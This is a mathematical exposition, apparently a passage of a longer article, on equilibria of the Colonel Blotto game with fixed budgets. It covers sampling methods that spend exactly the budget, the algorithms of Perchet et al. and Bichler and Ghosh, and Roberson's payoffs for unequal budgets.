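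The uniform case is all A needs. B's amounts have an atom at zero and therefore no density, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Perchet and colleagues spread the atom over a short interval $[0, \varepsilon]$. The new amount is uniform on $[0, \varepsilon]$ with probability $1 - q_i$ and uniform on $[0, \ell_i]$ with probability $q_i$, where

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \ell_i - \varepsilon}{\ell_i - \varepsilon}$$

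keeps the average at $p_i \ell_i/2$. The density is now high near zero and lower afterwards, as the theorem requires, so a coupling with constant total $b$ exists for every small $\varepsilon$. All these couplings stay within the same bounded box. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, some sequence of them converges to a coupling of B's original amounts, and the total is still always $b$.

This argument proves that B has a suitable strategy but doesn't show how to draw an allocation from it. Wang and Wang remark that it seems very difficult to write down an explicit joint distribution for amounts with different decreasing densities, although later work gave one for the amounts in this game.

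### The same equilibrium with fixed budgets

Suppose the criterion holds and both players use couplings that spend exactly their budgets. Each player's expected payoff depends only on the marginals, so the bounds from the direct proof for General Lotto still apply. B gets at most $b/2$ against A's strategy, and A gets at most $1 - b/2$ against B's. The strategies therefore form an equilibrium of Colonel Blotto, with the same payoffs as in General Lotto.

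Colonel Blotto allows fewer strategies than General Lotto. Removing strategies from a game can't create profitable deviations, so an equilibrium of General Lotto is also an equilibrium of Colonel Blotto if both of its strategies are allowed there.

The bounds hold even against an opponent who only has to meet the budget on average. So when the criterion is met, a player can guarantee the same payoff with a fixed budget as with one that holds only on average.

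In the example with battlefields worth 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and $b = 0.9$, the criterion holds because 0.40 is below 0.45. A's expected payoff is therefore 0.55 in Colonel Blotto as well.

Because the game is constant-sum, every other Colonel Blotto equilibrium must give the same payoffs, but this doesn't establish that it must have the same marginals. The argument that A's marginals are unique in General Lotto doesn't carry over, because it uses replies by B that overspend on some draws, which a fixed budget rules out. For three equal battlefields and equal budgets, every equilibrium does have uniform marginals, by a theorem of Roberson's that Bichler and Ghosh cite.

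### The example with four battlefields

For the earlier battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the criterion just holds when $b = 0.8$, because the largest value is exactly $b/2$. B's amounts on them range up to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, and each is zero with probability 0.2.

The fixed budget tightly limits which amounts can occur together. One time in ten, B sends more than 0.7 to battlefield 1, leaving less than 0.1 for the other three. One time in five, B sends nothing to battlefield 1, the most valuable, and must spend all 0.8 on the others. It must then send something to battlefield 2, because battlefields 3 and 4 can take at most 0.6 between them. With probability one, it also sends something to battlefield 3, because skipping it would require sending the maximum to both battlefields 2 and 4. If B drew the amounts independently, it would skip battlefields 1 and 2 together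 4% of the time.

With a smaller budget, B's General Lotto marginals no longer fit. The ranges stay the same, because they depend only on the values, but B's budget no longer covers the largest amounts:

| $b$ | Chance that B sends more than $b$ to battlefield 1 | Chance that B sends more than $b$ to battlefield 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0875 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0833 |

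For example, when $b = 0.5$, B contests battlefield 1 half the time, and three eighths of the amounts it then sends are between 0.5 and 0.8. B therefore sends more than its whole budget to battlefield 1 with probability 0.1875. It would overspend at least that often under any coupling, so any Colonel Blotto equilibrium must use different marginals for B.

A doesn't have this problem, because its condition requires only that no battlefield be worth more than half of the total, and 0.4 satisfies that. A can therefore still play its General Lotto marginals on a fixed budget and secure at least $1 - b/2 = 0.75$, which leaves B with at most 0.25. More generally, whenever the largest battlefield value lies between $b/2$ and $\tfrac12$, fixed budgets can lower B's equilibrium payoff compared with General Lotto but can't raise it.

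## How to draw allocations that always spend exactly the budget

When no battlefield is worth more than $b/2$, each player has a strategy that keeps the General Lotto marginals and spends exactly the budget on every draw. Playing it requires a method for turning random numbers into allocations. The early methods are geometric and cover symmetric games. For unequal budgets and arbitrary values, the method is an algorithm, and an exact version dates only from 2026.

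### Points on a hemisphere

With three equal battlefields and a budget of 1 each, players can draw their allocations using an equilateral triangle of height 1. Each side stands for a battlefield. The player picks a random point inside the triangle and sends each battlefield an amount equal to the point's distance from that battlefield's side. The three distances add up to 1 for any point inside the triangle, so the player always spends exactly the budget. The player must choose the point so that each distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3.

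Borel and Ville's disk strategy uses the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides. Its radius is 1/3, so the distance from any side to a point in the disk lies between 0 and 2/3. The player puts a hemisphere on top of the disk, picks a uniformly random point on its curved surface, and drops that point straight down onto the triangle. Picking a uniformly random point in the disk itself would produce middling amounts too often, because the disk is widest in the middle.

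The distances are then uniform because, as Archimedes showed, the area of a sphere's surface between two parallel planes that cut it depends only on how far apart the planes are. Slices near the edge are smaller around, but their surface slopes more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Vertical slices of the hemisphere that are parallel to one side of the triangle and equally thick therefore have equal surface area, so each distance from that side is equally likely. The hemisphere looks the same from every horizontal direction, so this holds for all three sides.

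To draw an allocation, the player picks an angle $\theta$ uniformly from the full circle and a height $h$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and sets $s = \sqrt{1-h^2}$. The three amounts are

$$\frac{1 + s\cos\theta}{3}, \qquad \frac{1 + s\cos(\theta - 120^\circ)}{3}, \qquad \frac{1 + s\cos(\theta + 120^\circ)}{3}.$$

The three cosines always add up to zero, so the total is 1. For example, $h = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0$ give $s = 0.8$ and the allocation (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The points are denser near the rim, with half of them landing in an outer ring that covers a quarter of the disk's area.

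### From a disk to two line segments

The disk is one of many solutions to this game. Gross and Wagner also spread the point over a regular hexagon inside the triangle, with a density that is zero at the centre and rises linearly to the perimeter. They then replaced the hexagon with six copies, each a third as wide, which together cover two thirds of its area and still give uniform marginals. Repeating the replacement produces ever finer "snowflakes", and after ten rounds the player uses less than 2% of the original hexagon's area. Gross and Wagner believed that all solutions have uniform marginals but couldn't prove it. Roberson's theorem later confirmed it.

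Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, presented a strategy that is simpler to describe than the earlier ones and uses a thinner set of allocations, with only one dimension. The construction also works for more than three battlefields.

The general formulas of Bichler and Ghosh give a strategy of this kind for three equal battlefields. The player sends battlefield 1 an amount $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 2/3, then splits the remaining $1-x$ between the other two battlefields so that their shares differ by 1/3. A coin toss decides which of the two gets the larger share. The larger share is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac{x}{2}$, which is uniform between 1/3 and 2/3, and the smaller is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac{x}{2}$, which is uniform between 0 and 1/3. Because each of these two battlefields is equally likely to get either share, the amount it receives is uniform between 0 and 2/3. In the triangle,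 these allocations form two line segments, and the player is equally likely to use either.

An opponent can't gain from knowing the recipe, because only the marginals affect expected payoffs. This holds even though the amounts on battlefields 2 and 3 always differ by exactly 1/3.

### Polygons for more battlefields and unequal values

The hemisphere method also works for three battlefields of different values when the budgets are equal. Gross and Wagner drew a triangle with sides proportional to the values, put a hemisphere on its inscribed circle, and dropped a random point from the hemisphere onto the triangle as before. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and the player divides its budget in proportion to their areas.

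Let side $i$ have length $v_i$, let $r$ be the radius of the circle, and let $h_i$ be the distance from the point to side $i$. The small triangle on that side has area $\tfrac12 v_i h_i$. The whole triangle has area $\tfrac12 r$, because the values sum to 1. The player therefore sends battlefield $i$

$$x_i = \frac{v_i h_i}{r}.$$

Since $h_i$ is uniform on $[0, 2r]$, this amount is uniform on $[0, 2v_i]$, as in General Lotto. The triangle exists only if each side is shorter than the other two combined, so each battlefield must be worth less than half of the total. If one is worth at least half, Gross and Wagner's colonel sends everything there.

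For any number of equal battlefields, they replaced the triangle with a regular polygon that has one side for each battlefield. The distances from a point inside the polygon to its sides still add up to a constant, and each distance is still uniformly distributed.

The problem is harder with more than three battlefields of unequal value, because a polygon with given side lengths may not have a circle that touches every side. Oliver Gross's follow-up memorandum, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, contains a method for the general symmetric case, in which the budgets are equal but the battlefield values may vary. Perchet and colleagues also credit this case to a 2002 paper by Jean-François Laslier on how two-party competition treats minorities. Thomas's *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* uses irregular polygons that have an inscribed circle to generalize a construction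 by Laslier and Nathalie Picard.

Such a polygon exists only for some values and some orders of the sides. The two tangents from a corner to a circle are equally long, so every side is the sum of two lengths, one for each of its corners. If the number of sides is even, the sum of every other side includes each corner's length exactly once, so the two alternating sets of sides must have equal totals. Values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 meet this condition if 0.4 is opposite 0.1 and 0.3 is opposite 0.2, since both pairs add up to 0.5. Values of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 fail it in any order, although they allow a suitable coupling when budgets are equal. Thomas relates the search for a good order to integer partitioning, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as close as possible.

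### Unequal budgets and equal battlefields

The polygon strategies contest every battlefield on almost every draw. Player B can't do that when its budget is smaller, because its marginals require it to skip each battlefield with probability $1-b$. Roberson solved this problem for $n$ equal battlefields.

Drawing an allocation is easy when $nb$, the average number of battlefields that B contests, is a whole number $k$. B can pick $k$ battlefields at random and divide its budget among them as if the others didn't exist. For example, with five battlefields and $b = 0.6$, B picks three and can divide its budget using either the hemisphere or the two line segments, scaled so that the amounts range up to 0.4 and add up to 0.6.

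If $b = 0.5$ instead, B has to contest 2.5 battlefields on average, for instance by switching between two and three. When it contests two, neither amount can exceed 0.4, so neither can be below 0.1. The draws with three contested battlefields therefore have to include more of these small amounts. Roberson's joint distributions do this by mixing amounts that are uniform on shorter intervals. Perchet and colleagues point out in an appendix that the ends of these intervals are numbers such as 0, $2/n$ and $b - 2/n$, which in this example are 0, 0.4 and 0.1.

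### Four unequal battlefields from one random number

In the earlier example with values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, A's amounts are uniform with upper limits of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A can get all four from a single number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$0.8(1-U), \qquad 0.6U, \qquad 0.4U, \qquad 0.2(1-U).$$

The terms with $1-U$ add up to $1-U$ and the terms with $U$ add up to $U$, so the total is always 1. Each amount is a constant times a uniform number, since $1-U$ is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the constants are the required upper limits. Some draws look like this:

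| $U$ | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 | Battlefield 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 1 |

This works because the battlefields fall into two groups with equal total value. The allocations to battlefields 1 and 4 rise when those to 2 and 3 fall, and vice versa. Few lists of values can be split equally like this, and B also has to skip battlefields, so a general method needs more steps.

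### Deciding which battlefields to contest

A general method is difficult when there are many battlefields. If each battlefield can receive any of 100 amounts and a computer stores the probability of every combination, ten battlefields require $100^{10}$ entries. Perchet and colleagues avoid this by reducing the problem to at most four random amounts, however many battlefields there are. Bichler and Ghosh use the same idea with quicker steps.

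Let $T$ be the player's budget, which is 1 for A and $b$ for B. The player contests battlefield $i$ with probability $p_i$ and, if it does, sends an amount drawn uniformly from $[0, \ell_i]$. Its average spending there is $r_i/2$, where $r_i = p_i \ell_i$, so the $r_i$ add up to $2T$.

The player first settles at random which battlefields it will contest. It takes two undecided battlefields, $i$ and $j$, and shifts weight from one to the other while keeping $r_i + r_j$ fixed. It stops as soon as it will either certainly contest or certainly skip one of them. It can shift the weight in either direction, so $r_i$ ends up at one of two values:

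$$\text{high} = \min(\ell_i,\; r_i + r_j), \qquad \text{low} = \max(0,\; r_i + r_j - \ell_j).$$

The player chooses the high value with probability $(r_i - \text{low})/(\text{high} - \text{low})$, which leaves the average of $r_i$ unchanged. Because the sum is fixed, the average of $r_j$ also stays the same.

In the example with $b = 0.8$, B contests every battlefield with probability 0.8, so the $r_i$ are 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16, which add up to 1.6. In one such step, B pairs battlefields 1 and 4, whose $r_i$ add up to 0.8. The high value for battlefield 1 is 0.8, which leaves nothing for battlefield 4. The low value is 0.6, which leaves battlefield 4 with its maximum of 0.2. B chooses the high value with probability $(0.64 - 0.6)/(0.8 - 0.6) = 0.2$.

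So one time in five, B contests battlefield 1 and skips battlefield 4. The rest of the time, B contests battlefield 4, and its chance of contesting battlefield 1 falls to $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Overall, B still contests battlefield 1 with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.8$, and battlefield 4 with probability 0.8.

B next does the same with battlefields 2 and 3. If two battlefields are still undecided after that, it pairs those as well. There are five possible results, and in each of them at most one battlefield is undecided:

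| Probability of this result | Chance of contesting 1 | Chance of contesting 2 | Chance of contesting 3 | Chance of contesting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Within each row, B's average spending is still exactly 0.8, so B can look for a coupling with a constant total in each row separately. The third row is the easiest because the amounts are uniform up to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first limit equals the sum of the other two. B can send $0.8(1-U)$, $0.6U$, nothing and $0.2U$, which always add up to 0.8.

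Each step decides at least one battlefield, so $n$ battlefields need at most $n-1$ steps. Perchet and colleagues compute the full list of results and probabilities in advance, like the table above, which takes time that grows at least as fast as $n^2$. Bichler and Ghosh make new random choices for each allocation and follow only one path, so the time grows in proportion to $n$.

### Merging what is left into three groups

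Every remaining battlefield has a uniformly distributed amount, except the undecided battlefield, if there is one. The player can merge several of these amounts into one, as in Wang and Wang's proof, and later divide it in proportion to their ranges.

The player goes through the battlefields in order and adds each one to the current group, as long as the group's total range is at most the budget $T$. A battlefield that doesn't fit starts a new group. Two consecutive groups have a combined range of more than $T$, since otherwise the first battlefield of the later group would have fitted into the earlier one. Four groups would therefore have a combined range of more than $2T$. But the ranges of the certain battlefields add up to at most $2T$, so there are at most three groups. Including the undecided battlefield, there are at most four amounts.

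This is why the random choices come first. Before them, B's ranges add up to 2 regardless of its budget, and no group can be longer than $b$. A weak B would otherwise have many groups, each of which it would sometimes have to skip.

For A in the example, the order of the battlefields changes the groups but not the strategy. In the order 1, 4, 2, 3, the groups are {1, 4} and {2, 3}, each with a range of 1, and A draws $U$ for one and uses $1-U$ for the other. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, there are three groups with ranges of 0.8, 1 and 0.2. The middle range equals the sum of the other two, so the amounts for the outer groups must rise and fall together to offset changes in the middle one, which gives A the same four formulas.

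### Coupling the last amounts on a grid

After the reduction, the player still needs a joint distribution for two, three or four amounts. If there are two groups and nothing is undecided, each group has a range equal to the budget, and the player can give one $TU$ and the other $T(1-U)$. Perchet and colleagues thought the harder cases had explicit formulas only under strict extra conditions, so they computed an approximate answer.

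The method rounds the amounts down to a grid and looks for a table of probabilities, with an entry for each combination of grid amounts for the three groups. The fourth amount doesn't need its own dimension because it is the rest of the budget. Rounding three amounts down can make their sum up to two grid steps too small, so the table also records this shortfall. The entries must give all four amounts the right marginal distributions.

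To fill in the table, Perchet and colleagues use Sinkhorn scaling. In its simplest form, this method adjusts a two-dimensional table of positive numbers until it has prescribed row and column totals. It multiplies each row by the factor that gives it the right total, then does the same for each column. This disturbs the row totals a little, so the method goes back to the rows. The disturbances shrink each round, and the process stops when all the totals are close enough. In the Blotto version, the table starts out full of ones and has four sets of totals, one for each amount. Each round rescales the table to correct the set that is furthest off. The process approaches the table with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread of all the tables with the right totals.

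After drawing an entry, the sampler adds a little randomness within the grid cell, divides the group amounts among their battlefields, and gives the undecided battlefield what is left. The total therefore equals the budget exactly, and only the marginals are approximate. The published procedure incorrectly draws the three group amounts independently, each in proportion to its own scaling factors, which ignores a factor in the finished table that depends on their sum. Drawing from the complete table fixes this and doesn't change the overall estimate of computation.

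That estimate is on the order of

$$n^2 + \varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

operations for a strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. It doesn't depend on the budgets or the values, provided that the coupling exists. Precision is expensive, though. Perchet and colleagues' bound on the size of the table grows like $(16/\varepsilon)^3$, which is about four billion for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and every round of scaling has to go through the whole table. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the second term at least sixteen times as large.

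### Coupling them exactly with line segments

Bichler and Ghosh replace the table with formulas. For three amounts, one of which may sometimes be zero, they list at most seven line segments on which every point is an allocation that spends exactly the budget. The player picks a segment at random, with probabilities given by the formulas, and then picks a uniformly random point on it. The two segments for three equal battlefields are a special case.

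B's most common result in the example, the first row of the table, shows how this works. B contests battlefield 1 half of the time, with amounts up to 0.8. Battlefield 2 has a range of 0.6, and battlefields 3 and 4 form a group with a range of $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. The formulas give three segments, which form the sides of a triangle:

| Probability | One end: battlefield 1, battlefield 2, group | Other end: battlefield 1, battlefield 2, group |
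|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.6 |

The amounts add up to 0.8 at every corner, so they also add up to 0.8 everywhere on the sides. Battlefield 1 gets nothing on the third segment, which B uses half of the time, and a uniform amount up to 0.8 on the other two. Battlefield 2 gets less than 0.2 on a third of the first segment and on all of the second. The probability of this is $\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac14 = \tfrac13$, as it should be for an amount uniform up to 0.6, and the amounts are evenly spread within each part of the range. The same holds for the group. If B picks the midpoint of the second segment, it sends 0.4 to battlefield 1, 0.1 to battlefield 2 and 0.3 to the group. The group's share divides into 0.2 and 0.1, so the allocation is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1).

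Four amounts take more work. Bichler and Ghosh think a direct construction from line segments probably exists, but they don't have one that covers every case. Instead, they usually split the four amounts into two pairs, add an auxiliary random amount to each pair, and use the three-amount formulas to give each trio a constant total. If the auxiliary amounts are $Z$ and $d - Z$ for some constant $d$, they add up to $d$, so removing them leaves four amounts whose total is also constant.

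This fails if the undecided battlefield has a long range but a small chance of being contested. Suppose that the budget is 1, that three groups each have a range of 0.6, and that the player contests the undecided battlefield one time in five, with amounts up to 1. The player then has to decide first whether to contest it:

- If it does, that battlefield takes 0.5 on average. The player draws the three group amounts from 0 to 1/3 instead of 0 to 0.6, so that they take the other 0.5.
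- If it doesn't, the groups have to use the whole budget. The player sends each of them more than 1/3 five times in nine, instead of four times in nine as the original distribution requires.

Averaged over both cases, each group's amount is again uniform up to 0.6. In the second case alone the amounts are not uniform, so Bichler and Ghosh need another round of random choices and a separate set of formulas to couple the amounts. They prove that this method works whenever the method with auxiliary amounts fails.

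The last step takes a fixed number of operations, so a complete draw takes time proportional to $n$. No method can be faster by more than a constant factor, because writing down $n$ amounts already takes time proportional to $n$. The strategies form an exact equilibrium, whereas the grid method only gets within $\varepsilon$ of one.

The method is exact if the computer can store any real number and draw perfectly uniform ones. Actual computers produce rational numbers from random bits, so they cannot draw from an exact equilibrium in games that require uniform marginals, such as the one with three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Bichler and Ghosh therefore also give a version for ordinary computers, which replaces each uniform draw with a random point from a fine grid. It still spends exactly the budget every time, because the formulas add up to the budget whatever numbers go into them.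 Its running time depends on the number of binary digits of precision, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, instead of on $\varepsilon^{-4}$ as in the grid method. Going from an accuracy of one in a hundred to one in a million takes about 13 more binary digits, while $\varepsilon^{-4}$ grows by a factor of $10^{16}$.

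## What happens when budgets are too unequal or one battlefield is too valuable

If some battlefield is worth more than $b/2$, B can't use its General Lotto marginals with a fixed budget. The method used to derive them can't be used to find new ones, because it treats each battlefield separately.

### A fixed budget turns replies into a knapsack problem

Suppose A always sends 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the battlefields worth those amounts, and B knows this and has a budget of 0.5. If B's budget has to hold only on average, B can send slightly more than A to every battlefield on almost half of the draws and nothing on the others. B then wins a value of almost 0.5 on average.

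With a fixed budget, B has to choose which battlefields to win on each draw. It can outbid A on battlefield 1, or on battlefields 2 and 4, and either choice gives it a payoff of 0.4. Battlefields 2 and 3 are together worth 0.5, but A's amounts there add up to exactly 0.5, which is B's whole budget, so B can't exceed both. With a budget of 0.501 it could, so the extra 0.001 would raise its payoff by 0.1. With an average budget, the same increase would add only about 0.001.

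This is a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Bichler and Ghosh show that replies always have this form when the opponent uses finitely many amounts. On each battlefield, B picks one of A's amounts, or zero, and either matches it or just exceeds it. The combination fits B's budget if the chosen amounts add up to at most $b$, or to less than $b$ if B exceeds any of them.

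A price per unit doesn't solve this problem. In the example, every battlefield gives B one unit of value per unit sent. If the price is below 1, B wants to win all four battlefields, and if it is above 1, B wants none. No price makes B want to spend 0.5 on a single draw. This doesn't matter when the budget only has to hold on average, because B can try to win all four battlefields in some draws and send nothing in others.

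The difficulty disappears when every battlefield is worth at most $b/2$. Against A's General Lotto marginals, B wins the same expected value per unit of budget however finely it divides that budget.

### Two equal battlefields

With two equal battlefields, a short geometric argument gives the solution. Let A send $x$ to battlefield 1 and $1-x$ to battlefield 2, while B sends $y$ and $b-y$. A wins battlefield 1 if $y < x$, and battlefield 2 if $y > x-(1-b)$. So A wins both if

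$$x-(1-b) < y < x.$$

This is an interval of length $1-b$. If $y$ lies outside it, each player wins one battlefield, apart from ties. B can never win both, because A's budget is at least as large.

A's task is therefore to catch $y$, which can be anywhere from 0 to $b$. Let $k$ be the smallest number of intervals that cover this whole range. If A picks one of these $k$ intervals at random, it catches $y$ with probability at least $1/k$, whatever B does. The intervals don't include their endpoints, so their total length has to exceed $b$, and

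$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{b}{1-b} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $k$ is at least 2, B can pick at random from $k$ evenly spaced values of $y$, starting at 0 and ending at $b$. These are at least $1-b$ apart, so no interval contains two of them. If both ends of A's interval fall on values that B uses, A gets a tie at each end, and the two ties are worth as much as catching one value. A therefore can't do better than $1/k$, and B's payoff is

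$$\frac12\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

When $b = 0.6$, two intervals of length 0.4 are enough. A can send 0.35 to a randomly chosen battlefield and 0.65 to the other. B can exceed 0.35 on only one battlefield, so it wins one only if it guesses where A sent less. If B sends its whole 0.6 to a randomly chosen battlefield, A can match that amount on at most one of the two. B's expected payoff is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.30 in General Lotto.

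| $b$ | $k$ | B's payoff, fixed budgets | B's payoff, average budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

B's payoff rises in steps as its budget grows. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 gains B nothing, because B still can't force A to use a third interval. At budgets of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, B's payoff rises to exactly the General Lotto payoff.

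The two games have the same payoffs at these points even though their marginals must differ. At $b = 2/3$, B sends 0, 1/3 or 2/3 to battlefield 1, each with probability 1/3, and the rest to battlefield 2. An opponent whose budget holds only on average could win almost 5/6 of the value against this strategy by sending slightly more than 1/3 to each battlefield half of the time and slightly more than 2/3 to each the rest of the time. A fixed budget of 1 doesn't let A exceed 1/3 on one battlefield and 2/3 on the other in the same draw, so A gets only 2/3 of the value. In this case, the effect of restricting A to a fixed budget exactly offsets the effect of restricting B.

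Gross and Wagner found the same payoffs in 1950. Their scoring subtracts losses from wins. With two equal hills of total value 1, the colonel's advantage is $1/m$, where $m$ is $1/(1-b)$ rounded down. This $m$ equals $k$, and converting the score to shares of the total value gives the formula above.

### Two battlefields of different value

Gross and Wagner's solution also covers unequal values. Let $c = v_2/v_1$. With the same $k$, their formula gives B

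$$\frac{c + c^2 + \dots + c^{k-1}}{(1+c)(1 + c + \dots + c^{k-1})}$$

if $k$ is at least 2, and nothing if $k = 1$. For $k=2$, which covers budgets from 1/2 up to 2/3, this is simply $v_1v_2$.

Suppose the battlefields are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and $b=0.6$. A sends 0.7 to battlefield 1 and 0.3 to battlefield 2 with probability 0.6, and swaps the amounts with probability 0.4. B sends everything to battlefield 1 with probability 0.4 and everything to battlefield 2 with probability 0.6. B attacks the less valuable battlefield more often because A leaves it weakly defended more often. Either attack earns B an expected $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

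As $b$ approaches 1, $k$ grows without limit, and B's payoff approaches the value of the less valuable battlefield, here 0.4. At $b=1$ the game is symmetric and B gets 0.5. A tiny budget advantage is therefore worth almost 0.1 to A, compared with almost nothing in General Lotto.

Gross and Wagner gave one optimal strategy for each player. According to Kovenock and Roberson, Macdonell and Mastronardi completed the characterization of the two-battlefield game in 2015. The blog post *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* explains their graphical method. The two budgets are parallel diagonal lines on a graph whose axes show the amounts sent to each battlefield, and a ray bounces between the lines. B plays in the $k$ triangles that the ray marks off under B's line. A plays in $k$ triangles under its own line whose amounts don't overlap with B's on either axis.

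At $b=0.6$, B therefore sends each battlefield either 0 to 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.6, while A sends either 0.2 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.8. These ranges alternate, and the strategies above stay within them.

### Three or more equal battlefields

Roberson found the equilibrium payoffs for any number of equal battlefields and any budgets. There are four cases, and the table assumes that A wins ties:

| Budget ratio | B's payoff |
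|---|---|
| $b > 2/n$ | $b/2$ |
| $1/(n-1) \le b \le 2/n$ | $2/n - 2/(n^2b)$ |
| $1/n < b < 1/(n-1)$ | $(2/n^2)(1-1/m)$, where $m$ is $b/(1-(n-1)b)$ rounded up |
| $b \le 1/n$ | 0 |

With five battlefields, the payoffs compare as follows:

| $b$ | B's payoff, fixed budgets | B's payoff, average budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.105 |
| 0.23 | 0.053 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
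| 0.30 | 0.133 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.171 | 0.175 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

In General Lotto, B concentrates on fewer and fewer battlefields as its budget $b$ shrinks. Kovenock and Roberson explain that with a fixed budget, B can't concentrate any further once $b$ falls to $2/n$, where it already contests only two battlefields on every draw. As $b$ falls from $2/n$ to $1/(n-1)$, B keeps splitting its budget uniformly between two random battlefields.

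In General Lotto, A's amounts range up to $2/n$. With fixed budgets, B can't send more than $b$ to any battlefield, so A has no reason to send more than $b$ either. A sends exactly $b$ to each battlefield with probability $2/(nb)-1$, and otherwise an amount uniform between 0 and $b$.

With $n=5$ and $b=0.3$, A matches B's whole budget on any given battlefield with probability 1/3. If B sends $y<0.3$ there, B wins the battlefield with probability $\tfrac23 \cdot y/0.3$. Each battlefield is worth 0.2, so B gets about 0.444 per unit of resources, compared with 0.5 in General Lotto. With its budget of 0.3, B therefore gets 0.133 in total instead of 0.15.

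A also needs a joint distribution whose allocations always sum to 1. This is easy to construct if $1/b$ is a whole number. With $n=5$ and $b=1/3$, A can send 1/3 to one battlefield chosen at random, pair up the other four, and split 1/3 uniformly at random within each pair. Each battlefield then gets exactly 1/3 with probability 1/5, as the formula requires.

*Errata* (Roberson, 2010) corrected the original theorem for this range. B's marginals are unique, but A's need not be, because the proof of uniqueness relied on continuous marginals and A's can have atoms here. It also moved the boundary case $b=2/n$ into this range.

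The boundary case $b = 2/n$ shows why the correction was necessary. Suppose A sends $1/n$ to every battlefield. B can exceed this on one battlefield but not on two, so B's payoff is at most $1/n$, which equals $b/2$. This fixed allocation is therefore optimal for A, and so is randomizing with the uniform General Lotto marginals. B still has to randomize. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, note that for $b$ above $1/n$ the game has no equilibrium in which both players use a fixed allocation.

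If $b$ is between $1/n$ and $1/(n-1)$, A can match B's whole budget on all but one battlefield and still have something left for the last. The marginals from the previous range no longer work, because under them A sometimes sends almost nothing to one battlefield, which would leave it with more than it could usefully spend on the others.

For example, when $n=5$ and $b=0.23$, $m=3$. A picks two battlefields at random and sends 0.23, B's whole budget, to each of the other three, which leaves 0.31. A uses a third of B's budget, about 0.077, as a unit and sends the chosen pair (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1) units with equal probability. Each option uses four units, or about 0.307, which is within the 0.31 A has left.

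Each step that B exceeds on a battlefield raises its chance of winning there by $\tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac13$. B can exceed at most two steps in total, because three would take more than 0.23. Its payoff is therefore at most $0.2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{2}{15} = 0.053$. B can guarantee this payoff by picking two battlefields at random and sending them $(0, 0.23)$, $(0.115, 0.115)$ or $(0.23, 0)$ with equal probability.

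The players in effect play the two-battlefield game on a random pair, so the payoff again rises in steps. With five battlefields, the first step runs from $b=1/5$ to $2/9$ and the second from $2/9$ to $3/13$. The steps get shorter as $b$ approaches 1/4.

**Budgets of $1/n$ or less.** A can send $1/n$ to every battlefield and win them all. General Lotto still gives B $b/2$ here.

### Ties and the existence of an equilibrium

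When no battlefield is worth more than $b/2$, A's equilibrium marginals have no atoms, so ties have probability zero and the tie rule doesn't affect the solution. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* reports Roberson's remark that the tie rule often doesn't matter but may have to change for an equilibrium to exist. The rule has to change once A sends exactly $b$ with positive probability.

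In the example with $n=5$ and $b=0.3$, suppose the players split ties equally. B could then send its whole budget to one battlefield, where it would win two thirds of the time and tie otherwise, for an expected payoff of $0.2(\tfrac23+\tfrac16) = 0.167$ instead of 0.133. To prevent this, A has to send slightly more than 0.3. If A plays as though B had 0.301, B gets no more than 0.1338.

A could always do better with a smaller margin, and there is no smallest margin, so A can get as close as it likes to the best possible payoff but can't reach it. The game therefore has ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium. Kovenock and Roberson avoid this problem with a suitable tie rule, such as giving ties to A.

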